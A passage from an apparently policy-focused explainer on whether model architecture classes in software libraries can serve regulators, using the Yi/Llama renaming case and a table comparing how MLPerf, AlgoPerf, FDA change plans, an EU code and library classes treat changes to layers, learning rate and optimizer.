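Identical designs can also have different classes. In 2023 the Chinese company 01.AI released its Yi model with its own class. Users pointed out that Yi was essentially Meta's Llama design with two kinds of weight renamed, and the company switched to the Llama names. Conversely, one class can cover several designs, because the settings file for a Llama model can change the activation function or the position encoding without changing the class.

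The system works because its purpose is narrow. If the class is wrong, the weights usually fail to load or the model produces nonsense, and somebody corrects the file. The software checks the names and shapes of the weights, but it can't detect whether a developer trained them with a different mask. If an approved class name exempted a model from inspection, companies would have a reason to fit new designs into old classes by adding options. A regulator could still use the class as a first filter, then compare the code and settings with an approved copy.

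### The same changes under different rules

The table applies the rules to three changes in the 32-layer model.

| Rules | 40 layers | New learning rate | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, closed division | Not allowed | Allowed if the test's rules list it | Not allowed unless listed |
| AlgoPerf | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| FDA change plan | Allowed if planned and tested | Allowed if planned and tested | Allowed if planned and tested |
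| EU code's comparison | Depends on scores and expected risk | Depends on scores and expected risk | Depends on scores and expected risk |
| Library class | Same class | Same class | Same class |

AlgoPerf is the only one of the five rulebooks whose decisions depend mainly on the line between a model and its training. MLPerf fixes nearly everything in both, while the FDA and the EU code judge changes to either by their effects. AlgoPerf's organizers could draw the line because they wrote the models and decided which functions contestants could edit. An AI regulator would start with models that companies had written, and would have to agree with each company on where to divide the code before freezing any of it.
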